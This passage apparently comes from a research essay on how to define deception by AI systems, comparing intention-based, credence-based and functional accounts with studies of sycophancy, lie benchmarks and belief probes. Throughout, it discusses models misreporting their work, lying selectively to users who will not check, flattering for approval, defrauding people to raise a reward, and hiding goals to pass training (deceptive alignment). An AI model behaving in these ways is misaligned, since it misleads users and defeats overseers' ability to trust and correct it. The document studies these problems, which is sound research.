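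A definition that broad is of little use for deciding which AI systems deceive, since almost any system leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. The mishaps therefore show that a definition must require something besides a false belief, but the added requirement need not be an intention. Outcome-based definitions exclude Steffi's remark without requiring one. Requiring an intention also wouldn't exclude every honest mishap. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no talk and tells Paul so, she intends him to believe it, and only a condition on her own belief excludes the case.

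### Intention without access to a mind

Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, unlike their 2022 one, requires an intention, which they define by the agent's behaviour. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting as it did. The test is whether the agent would have acted differently if the effect had already been secured. The agent must also intend the best outcome its influence could bring about. It deceives a target if it intends the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the agent does not believe it.

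Their main example is the game of attack and defence that Sahbane and colleagues later used to compare training methods. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. Suppose the target attacks only when it sees a retreat.

| Signaller's type | Signaller's choice | Target's response | Signaller's payoff | Target's payoff |
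|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreats | Attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defends | Holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

Both types of signaller do best by defending. Nine in ten signallers are strong, so the target is usually right to hold back, and it can't do better by changing its policy either.

Suppose the target would never attack, whatever the signaller did. A weak signaller would get 3 for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. In the actual game it defends to prevent an attack, so it intends the target to hold back. The target acts as though it knew every signaller was strong, and it would attack the weak ones if it could identify them. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of belief, it therefore believes that the weak signallers are strong, so they deceive it.

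In a second example, one submarine tells another where a minefield is, over a noisy channel. Suppose the mines are either to the east or to the west, and interference reverses one message in ten. The sender tells the truth, but one time in ten the receiver comes to believe that the safe side is the dangerous one. The sender intends to influence the receiver's course, since it would not need to send the message if the receiver were already going to steer clear. But it intends the receiver to take a safe course and does not intend the decision the receiver makes after a garbled message, so it has not deceived the receiver.

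Kenton and colleagues' definition gives the same result without mentioning intention, because the sender gains nothing when the receiver steers into the mines.

The test is harder to apply to a trained model than to the game, which assumes that each player has the best policy available. Suppose we guarantee that the user will be confident in the repair whatever the repair assistant reports. The trained assistant would still report success on every job, as it learned to do, so by this test it did not intend to influence the user. But if the developer retrained it under the same guarantee, with a small reward for accurate reports, it would learn to admit its failures. This suggests that the false reports did depend on their influence on the user. If we apply the test through retraining, "intention" describes how the reward shaped the policy, which is close to what outcome-based definitions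 already require.

### What a transcript can show

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate why in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, with an example in which a model falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same words for any of three reasons. It may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have access to the negative evidence but agree with the user because RLHF rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

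Auditors often have only a transcript to work from. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) present a system for auditing AI models and test it on deception in conversations. They considered counting only intentional falsehoods but rejected this because "intent is not identified from the transcript alone". Instead, they count a statement or implication as deceptive if it either conflicts with the facts supplied for the audit or expresses more certainty than those facts support, and if correcting it could plausibly change what the user does. For example, "I ran the code and the tests passed" counts as deceptive if the transcript shows that no code ran.

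Leaving intention out of the definition did not make the results objective. In the main audit, a language model playing a user held 120 conversations of up to six turns with each of three models, and other language models judged the transcripts. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each judge found free of deception.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under audit | Opus 4.7 under audit | Grok 4.3 under audit |
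|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 rated itself the most honest of the three, while Grok rated it the least honest. Judges also disagreed about particular conversations even when their totals were similar. GPT-5.5 and Opus gave GPT-5.5's transcripts nearly the same overall score, but of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 10. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual errors.

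The scoring rule also affects the results, because a conversation fails if it breaches any one of ten criteria. If a judge wrongly found a breach of each criterion 2 per cent of the time, and these errors were independent, about 18 per cent of perfectly honest conversations would fail.

Fogliato and colleagues base their argument on what an auditor can measure. That is a good reason to audit without waiting for proof of intention, but a property can belong in a definition even if one kind of evidence never reveals it. Researchers can also look for intention by changing a model's incentives or examining its internal activity. Meeting Fogliato and colleagues' definition does not establish that any user formed a false belief or that the model gained from one, so an audit that uses it provides only partial evidence of deception in the outcome-based sense.

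### Functions that nobody planned

*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) defines deception by function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function. A state is deceptive, on this account, if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it does so. That function can come from an intention, as with a politician's lie, but it can also come from natural selection without anyone having planned it, as with a predatory firefly's flash.

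This account also separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms its neighbours. But capuchins have this call because it gave accurate warnings often enough, so its function is not to misinform. Similarly, if a sudden mutation made many animals misuse a signal, *Deception* counts this as a collective error, because the mutation did not spread by misinforming anyone. The selection can be recent, as long as misinforming others explains why the trait has recently persisted. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people, whose behaviour can have the function of misleading others even if they did not intend to deceive.

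Under this account, a model makes an error the first time it says something false and happens to be believed. Its later falsehoods are deceptive if training made them common because listeners believed them.

Benefit and function usually go together in training, because reward reinforces behaviour, but a message can bring a benefit by misleading someone without having a deceptive function. Suppose a fault in the repair assistant's display sometimes drops the word "not" from "the repair does not work", and the user responds with a thumbs-up. The false belief raises the reward, so the message meets Kenton and colleagues' conditions for deception. But training would reinforce what the assistant wrote, which was an honest report of failure. Misleading users is not the reason the fault persists, so the fault has no deceptive function, and neither does the interference between the submarines. The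 fault would gain one if the developer noticed the higher ratings and left it in place because of them.

RLHF complicates the comparison with animals because the outputs it reinforces usually go to a reward model instead of a person. These outputs become common because they score well, and they mislead people later because the reward model imitates human judgement. A wing pattern that evolved to deter one predator could similarly fool another species. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from two automatic tests, with no listener. The function of the misleading programs was to pass those tests, so on the functional account they were not deceptive, although they misled the evaluators.

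### Sensitivity to benefit

A middle position replaces intention with a test of whether a system deceives more when deception is rewarded. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception as influencing someone by inducing false beliefs. They call it strategic if it depends on rewards, incentives or instructions, so that the system would produce true output if that were better rewarded. They concede that the non-strategic kind might be better called "misleading output", but use "deception" for both because researchers often can't tell which kind they have found.

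Shi and colleagues distinguish "behavioural" from "strategic" deception and set a stricter test for strategic deception. They require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose its output on that basis. Sensitivity to incentives is some evidence of this but is not enough to establish it.

Taylor and Bergen's experiments are a useful test of the middle position because they varied the benefit of a false message. The table shows how many of the 18 models misstated their choices significantly more often in the standard game, where the players' interests conflicted, than in each variation.

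| Variation on the standard game | Models that misstated their choices more in the standard game |
|---|---|
| Every payoff is zero | 11 |
| Both players can get their best result together | 4 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 |
| The prompt includes a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 |

The change in the order of play is the most informative because it keeps the payoffs the same and removes only the message's power to influence the other player. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test, in which an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed. The resemblance is imperfect because the model here can't influence the other player's choice, but that choice isn't necessarily the one the model wants. Still, 11 models behaved roughly as a system with such an intention would. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about whether language models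 have intentions. They compare their results to birds that feign injury, which need not intend to deceive anyone.

The effect of the payoffs is less certain, because it remained significant in only four models after Taylor and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons. The cooperative game may also have given models a reason to mislead. Its options were a high payoff that depended on the other player's cooperation and a safe one that did not. In 244 trials a model announced the cooperative option and chose the safe one, while the reverse happened in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, but they also consider that the models may have handled the numbers in the payoff tables badly. Models may therefore have reacted to a table full of zeros for some reason other than the absence of a benefit.

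Such sensitivity is evidence of an intention in Ward and colleagues' sense if the experimenters vary the benefit that comes through the listener's response. Varying other benefits is not enough, because the AI in the SmartVault game would stop giving unreadable coordinates if it got no reward for them, even though it has no goal concerning what the human believes.

The middle position also misses fixed habits. The next table compares it with Ward and colleagues' definition of intention and with the functional account.

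| Case | Intended? | Sensitive to benefit now? | Function of misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi's talk on "Lewis" | No | No | No |
| Garbled message between submarines | No | No | No |
| Weak signaller that defends to avoid attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it defends because this fools the target |
| Repair assistant's first lucky false report | No | No | No |
| Repair assistant that always reports success | Only if the test allows retraining | No | Yes |

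All three approaches exclude the honest mishaps that motivated the intention requirement. They classify the last case differently, and that case is the simplest policy that a reward for a given belief can produce. The functional account handles it best because it depends on how the habit arose.

### Indifference to truth

Another objection is that a model trained on approval produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the term to any process that earns rewards for convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of indifference to truth and reports that RLHF is associated with more of it. RLHF also made true but misleading statements more frequent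 and more harmful.

Frankfurt, however, contrasts bullshit with lying, and deception does not require a lie. Even definitions that require an intention can cover a speaker who is indifferent to the truth. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a real but reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce adds a fake one so that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit, whichever of the two she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and reports seeing a rabbit. Alyce does not know which one Evelyn is looking at, but on this view Alyce has deceived her.

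Bullshit is a property of how the assistant chooses its reports, while deception in the outcome-based sense also depends on what the user comes to believe. If the assistant reports success on ten repairs regardless of whether they worked, and six did, all ten reports are bullshit, but only the four false ones can deceive a trusting user about the repair.

Indifference to truth is already a premise of the argument about training signals, which concerns rewards that ignore whether a belief is true. Someone who calls the resulting reports bullshit accepts that premise and gives no reason to doubt the conclusion that the reward favours false reports after failures.

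A policy trained on such a reward need not be indifferent itself. In Taylor and Bergen's competitive game, the highest rate of misstatement was about 50 per cent, the rate expected if a model's messages were unrelated to its choices. But many of the same models misstated their choices less often when doing so could not benefit them, so their messages did depend on their choices in those conditions. Likewise, an assistant that admits to crashes, which users notice, but conceals silent failures must distinguish between the two.

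Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives indifference a similar role in defining manipulation, a broader category than deception. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. For example, a website owner might use software that tests several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells the most. The winning design may rely on tricks the owner never thought of. The owner did not intend to trick anyone, but was careless about how the design would influence visitors. A developer who trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings without finding out what earned them is in much the same position.

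### Misleading effects in law

Consumer law has long dealt with companies that mislead people without any proven intention to do so. The US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception sets out three conditions: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, it must be misleading from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. If a company's AI assistant claims to have made repairs that it did not make, the claim could meet all three conditions even if nobody at the company planned it.

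State of mind still matters for some penalties. For example, civil penalties for breaking one of the Commission's trade rules depend on whether the company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that its conduct was unlawful.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that distortion was the goal. Under the Act's recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm either. But manipulative or deceptive techniques must still be "purposefully" so, which makes it less clear that the article covers a technique that a model picked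 up in training and nobody chose.

These rules do not settle what deception is, because legislators can set a low standard of proof to protect consumers, whatever the word ordinarily means. Klenk distinguishes two ways of judging a definition. One is whether it fits all and only the cases that people recognise, and the other also considers the practical and moral effects of using it. Requiring an intention does better on the first test if we start from how people talk about each other. The second test matters more for regulating or training AI systems. Auditors can rarely test for an intention, so requiring one would exclude much of the behaviour they are looking for.

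### What intention would add

Knowing whether a system intends to mislead would help predict what it will do in situations its training did not cover. For example, two repair assistants might have given identical reports so far, one saying "the repair works" out of habit and the other saying it to convince the user. If a user asks to see the test results, the first might simply show them, while the second has a reason to alter them. If a user is certain to run the program, the first will probably still claim success, while the second may admit the failure to avoid being caught.

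Shi and colleagues expect the remedies to differ too. They think better training signals and calibration can correct behavioural deception, but that developers must address strategic deception by constraining the system's objectives and limiting what it knows about its situation. They also argue that the training distribution limits the risk from behavioural deception, while only the system's capabilities limit the risk from strategic deception. These are plausible expectations, not experimental results, and they treat the two kinds as ends of a continuum. Some researchers are looking for differences inside the models. Both kinds of model might represent the correct answer while stating a false one, but a strategic deceiver should also represent what the listener believes and what the model would gain by misleading them.

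Intention also matters for blame, though Jones and Bergen leave open who is responsible when a model misleads people. If the assistant misleads people only out of habit, it makes little sense to blame the assistant rather than the people who trained it, and how much they are to blame depends partly on what they knew. A developer who learns that a reward favours false reports and keeps using it is more to blame than one who had no way of knowing, even though users are misled equally.

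The training signal does not depend on whether deception requires an intention. If the reward equals a trusting user's credence, a false report of success after a failed repair receives 0.931 and an honest report of failure receives 0.143. An assistant that planned the false report receives the same reward as one that produced it by chance, and in both cases training makes the report more likely.

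A signal can nevertheless favour policies that behave as though they had an intention. Suppose that half of the users always test the program, that the assistant can tell which users these are, and that the developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a test exposes a false report. A test that reveals a failed repair lowers the user's credence to zero. After failed repairs, the assistant's average reward is then 0.07 if it is always honest, −0.03 if it always claims success, and 0.47 if it claims success only to users who will not test the program. The penalty makes lying to everyone score worse than honesty, but training on this signal would still favour an assistant that lies only to users who will not test, whether it does this by planning or by having learned which users never check.

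## Whether a deceiver must know that what it conveys is false

An assistant might behave exactly as though it intended users to believe that its repairs work, while itself thinking it highly probable that they do. Many people would call its false reports mistakes. To exclude such cases, some researchers require that a deceiver's own credence differ from what it conveys. Self-awareness is a separate requirement, and a system can meet the credence requirement without being self-aware.

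### The mistaken umpire

Ward and colleagues illustrate the credence requirement with a tennis umpire who sees the ball accurately 99 per cent of the time. The umpire thinks a ball was in, calls it in, and is wrong. The umpire meant the player to believe the call, and the player's belief is false, but the umpire has not deceived anyone. The 2023 causal definition excludes this case by requiring that the speaker not believe what it conveys.

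Outcome-based definitions exclude the umpire for a different reason. The umpire makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 calls, and if these favour both players equally, they don't serve any objective the umpire has. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, give the similar example of a player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. We can't tell from a single call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake, but we can from a repeated pattern.

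The two approaches disagree when mistakes are sincere but one-sided. Suppose the crowd applauds calls that favour the home player, and over the years the umpire comes to see close balls the home player's way. All ten mistakes now favour the home player because of the applause. The umpire has become deceptive on an outcome-based definition, but none of the calls meets the credence requirement, because the umpire believes each one.

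### How much the speaker must know

Definitions differ in what the deceiver must believe or know. Carson requires only that the speaker not believe the statement is true, as do Ward and colleagues. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes of a model's internal activity to look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Summerfield and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a deceiver mislead others while "privately maintaining an accurate representation" of the facts.

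Suppose the repair assistant has a credence of 0.5 that its repair works and reports success, but the repair fails. It doesn't believe that the repair works, so it meets Carson's condition. But it doesn't believe that the repair failed either, so it isn't knowingly saying something false, and it has no accurate representation to keep private. The strongest version therefore excludes a speaker who bluffs about something they don't know, as Michael did about the bridge.

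Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with evidence. They compare research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and read human abilities into their animals. Because a false statement from a language model may be an ordinary factual error, they advise caution with words like "deception" unless an experiment shows that the model represented the truth. This is sound advice for anyone making claims about a model's mind, but it is a weaker reason for excluding bluffs from the definition. A bluffer has no grounds for the claim and misleads the listener in the same way a liar does.

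What counts as believing also matters. Ward and colleagues test belief by how an agent would act if it knew the facts, so a tester could show the repair assistant clear proof that a repair failed. If the assistant still reports success, then by this test it never believed its report, whatever probability a measurement of its internal state gives. If it changes its report, its original report was sincere by the same standard. Under this test, the credence requirement therefore excuses fewer flatterers than it would if belief were an internal probability.

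### Honesty and truthfulness

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish an honest AI system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids saying what is false. An honest system can still say something false if its beliefs are wrong, and a dishonest one can say something true by accident. Chen and colleagues' condition (iii) compares the listener's belief with the speaker's, so it is about honesty in this sense.

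Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also draw this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They measure honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. They object that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model seems more honest merely because it knows more.

A definition that depends on what the speaker believes makes deception a kind of dishonesty. Under an outcome-based definition, an honest system can deceive if its errors form a pattern that benefits it. The difference matters in practice only if training can produce such a system.

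### A flatterer that believes its own reports

Training changes a model's internal workings as well as its outputs, so it might change what the model believes. Suppose training on ratings leaves the repair assistant with a credence of 0.95 that each repair worked, including those that failed. It honestly reports success each time. Its users are as wrong as if it were lying, and it receives the same reward, but it does not meet even the weakest version of the credence requirement.

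A developer who tries to train away dishonesty could make this outcome more likely. Suppose the reward equals the trusting user's credence from the earlier calculations, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever a lie detector finds that a report contradicts the assistant's own credence. The rewards after a failed repair are as follows.

| Assistant | Report | User's credence | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
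| Honest, knows the repair failed | Failure | 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Lies, knows the repair failed | Success | 0.931 | 1 | −0.069 |
| Wrongly believes the repair works | Success | 0.931 | 0 | 0.931 |

The penalty makes lying score worse than honesty, but a system scores best when it believes the false thing it says. Ward and colleagues pointed out this weakness in honesty requirements in 2022.

False beliefs can also reduce a system's reward. An assistant that recognises a failed repair can try again, while one that thinks it has succeeded will stop. Suppose a second attempt works half the time, and the developer gives a bonus for each working repair. The honest assistant then averages 0.537 plus half the bonus on these jobs, and the self-convinced one still gets 0.931, so the honest assistant does better if the bonus is more than about 0.79. But someone has to find out which repairs work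 before the bonus can be given. The pressure towards self-conviction is therefore strongest where nobody checks the work and the system has no other use for the truth.

#### Changing a model's beliefs on purpose

Some kinds of training can change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Their most successful method was to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as textbooks and news articles, written as though the fact were true.

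They tested the depth of the new belief by checking whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

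Models trained on documents often passed all three tests. They defended their false beliefs through four turns of debate with another model, and usually kept them when told that their training had included something false. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt also used the false fact in tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged, and their internal activity differed from the activity associated with genuine knowledge.

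Training instilled implausible claims less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. "This repair works" is usually plausible, so training may instil it more easily than a false law of physics. However, the training documents presented the falsehood as true in many settings, whereas a thumbs-up only rewards saying it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a related effect from training on reactions, which is somewhat closer to a model learning from its own statements. Neither study shows that rewarding a model with approval instils beliefs.

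### Whether approval training changes beliefs or only claims

*Machine Bullshit* provides the most direct evidence on this question. It uses 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a customer asks for a product with a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a list of each product's features, but the customer can see only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each scenario. In one, the list shows that the cheapest product has the feature. In another, it shows that the product lacks the feature, and in the third, it leaves this unspecified. They compared two small models before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

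The table gives the percentage of responses that claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list shows | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

After training, both models usually told customers that the product had the feature even when the list showed it did not. To estimate what the models believed, the researchers asked them a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability of each answer's first token. Training made positive claims much more common, especially when the measured belief in them was low. The researchers conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

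The claims themselves support this conclusion. The trained Llama-3 model claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when it was present than when it was absent, so it must still have been using the list. It also made the claim less often when the list showed that the feature was absent than when the list left its presence unknown, so knowing the truth still made the model less likely to make a false claim.

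The strength of the credence requirement matters in the unspecified cases, where the assistant has no accurate representation of the feature. Summerfield and colleagues' condition excludes the assistant's claims about the feature unless knowing that the information is missing counts as an accurate representation. Carson's condition covers these claims if the assistant does not believe them. In the Llama-3 model, such unfounded claims rose by 64 percentage points, compared with 56 for claims that contradicted the list.

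The breakdown of claims by level of belief is better evidence of self-conviction than the paper's index of indifference to truth. The index is one minus the strength of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims, and it rose by 0.285 after training. But if a model sincerely came to believe that every product had every feature, its beliefs and claims would hardly vary, and their correlation would be a poor measure of whether they agreed.

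The experiment also tests for self-conviction where it is least likely. The prompt lists the truth, so the assistant would have to misread it to deceive itself. The repair assistant has to judge its own code, which leaves more room for error in its own favor. An answer to a multiple-choice question also may not reveal the belief that guides the model in conversation with a customer.

#### When the verdict cannot be checked

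Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked inside models trained on a reward that often favoured a false verdict. In their main task, a model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. It received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a proof, and a larger one for answering "underivable" with a valid refutation. The starting model's refutations were valid 77 per cent of the time. If the fixed reward was more than about 77 per cent of the larger one, bluffing initially earned more on average, and training could lead the model to call almost everything derivable.

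Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to separate derivable from underivable cases. When they applied it to ten models whose honesty had collapsed, it still scored a random derivable case higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth and were bluffing.

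However, the probe's scores for the underivable cases had risen. With its original cutoff, the probe now classed 55 to 98 per cent of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. Similarly, suppose someone's credence that a bad repair works rises from 0.1 to 0.7, while their credence that a good repair works rises from 0.9 to 0.95. They can still tell good repairs from bad ones, but they now think both probably work. The probe's scores are not credences, so the result fits either a bluff or a partial change of belief.

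The model had three billion parameters, the task was artificial, and the reward did not depend on any listener's approval. The reward resembled approval in one respect, because the model received it for a verdict whether or not the verdict was true.

### What a probe measures

It is also hard to tell whether a probe has found what a model believes or the answer it is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for telling an ally the bit and telling a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be tracking either one.

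In one experiment, a trained Gemma-2-9B model lied to rivals every time, but the true values of the bits could still be read from its internal state. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals ranked the bits correctly every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies ranked the bits in conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards, with the true 1s scoring above the true 0s only 0.6 per cent of the time. That second result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

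Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe on a model before training rewarded it for bluffing. If the model mostly answered correctly at that stage, the true answer was usually also the one it gave, so the probe may partly measure how strongly the model leans towards an answer. That could explain why the probe's scores rose as the model's answers changed, even if its beliefs stayed the same.

Jayabahu's experiment does not show that the model used the bit. The bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of it. This is a general problem for Summerfield and colleagues' requirement, because a model can contain information from which a researcher could work out the truth even when nothing in the model treats it as the truth.

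#### Inferring belief from choices

Researchers can instead infer a belief from many decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

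It predicted them well for the most capable models, putting pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but much less well for weaker models. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

For the repair assistant, the method would compare its report with its other choices, such as whether it would bet on the repair or recommend a backup first. A liar's choices should imply a lower credence than its report does, while the choices of a flatterer that believes its own report should all fit a high credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a related test. If a model's stated probability captures what it believes, its actions should provide no further information about the truth. An assistant that gives every repair a probability of 0.9, but recommends backups mainly for those that later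 fail, knows more about which repairs will fail than its stated probabilities show.

Smolin and Wilder's questions all concern statements that are either true or false, and their models had no particular reason to mislead anyone. A system that lied consistently across all 16 questions would seem to believe its lie. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change as it reasons, so a single report may not correspond to a single belief. The assistant might doubt a repair at the start of its reasoning but be confident in it by the end.

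Something like this may happen when users push models towards a wrong answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares written reasoning with final answers in models that handle images and text. The rates of sycophancy in the two differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges and 0.77 in longer conversations. When a model gave in to the user, its reasoning was usually sycophantic too, with little sign of private disagreement. The models may have been persuaded, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to belief. The study also concerns pressure in conversation, not the effects of training.

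### Honesty under pressure

MASK applies the credence requirement to 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, three times in the same way and, for yes-or-no statements, two more times indirectly. If the model's neutral answers are consistent but it contradicts them under pressure, Ren and colleagues count the pressured answer as a lie.

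They tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. In the rest, models lied, evaded the question, refused, or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded, refused or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27 per cent of cases.

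Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief for it to contradict. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies.

Two checks support the labels. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated process 86.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the labels in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases.

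MASK provides less evidence about training signals, because the pressure to lie comes from the prompt and the researchers did not compare models before and after training on approval. They built the intent to mislead into the examples without testing for it, so some models may have lied only because they were following an instruction. Most importantly, a model that believed its own flattery would give the same false answer to the neutral questions as it gives under pressure, and would be scored as honest but inaccurate. If further training made a lying model believe its lies, its honesty score would improve.

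*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) has a similar limitation. It examines sycophancy only where the model answers a neutral prompt correctly. This avoids confusing sycophancy with ignorance, but it also excludes sycophantic models whose training has made their neutral answers wrong.

The evidence suggests that the models studied so far often retain the truth while asserting something else. A definition that requires a deceiver to believe that what it conveys is false would therefore cover much of their behaviour. The evidence does not show that this will continue under stronger or longer training, and common measures of honesty would tend to miss a change.

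### Lying without knowing about training

Self-awareness can mean at least two things. A speaker might be aware of the difference between what it thinks and what it says, or it might know what it is and what is happening to it, for example that it is an AI system in training. Researchers call the second kind situational awareness.

GPT-4o's admissions in MASK may not be evidence of the first kind, because a model can answer "did you lie?" by checking its earlier statement against the facts, just as it would check someone else's. Summerfield and colleagues warn against a similar inference, noting that a network's ability to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

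Steven Byrnes argues in the essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* that deception does not require situational awareness. Suppose a developer gives an AI a real bank account and trains it with positive reward when the balance rises and negative reward when it falls. A capable enough system might learn to send emails that trick people into transferring money. It could lie deliberately in these emails without knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it, just as people can commit fraud without knowing anything about neuroscience or evolution.

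Byrnes, however, accepts the credence requirement and counts only knowing falsehoods as deception. In Byrnes's view, human judgement gives a system a reason to flatter, but the flattery is deceptive only if the system knows it is false. When GPT-4 was current, Byrnes was unsure whether language models flattered users knowingly or sincerely, and expected any sincere flattery to disappear as models became more capable. *Machine Bullshit* suggests that even small models can make flattering claims that contradict their own information. But greater capability does not by itself rule out sincere flattery, since Slocum and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model false beliefs that it could defend.

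On an outcome-based definition, the fraudulent AI counts as deceiving its victims because their false beliefs raise the bank balance. The balance is a signal that doesn't score people's beliefs, but the easiest way to raise it is to influence what people believe.

### Hiding goals to get through training

*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines a narrower kind of deception. Strategic deception is an attempt to systematically cause false beliefs in order to bring about some outcome. The attempt need not succeed, but it must be goal-directed. Under this definition, a model that flatters users only because it learned the habit from its training data is not strategically deceptive.

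Apollo Research based this definition partly on Ward and colleagues', but dropped the condition that the speaker not believe the statement. One of its reasons was that a person who thinks something is likely false, but isn't certain, may still deceive others about it. This is a good objection to requiring certainty, but not to Ward and colleagues' condition, because a person who thinks a statement is likely false already doesn't believe it.

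In deceptive alignment, an AI has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to achieve them. The AI behaves well when it thinks it is under close oversight, because it understands that its designers might otherwise retrain or restrict it. Apollo Research compares such an AI to students who pretend to care about a course until they have passed the exam.

This kind of deception usually requires some situational awareness, though how much is disputed. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the system only needs to represent the training pressure on it and adapt its behaviour accordingly, and need not know who is training it or how.

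#### What the outcome-based view misses

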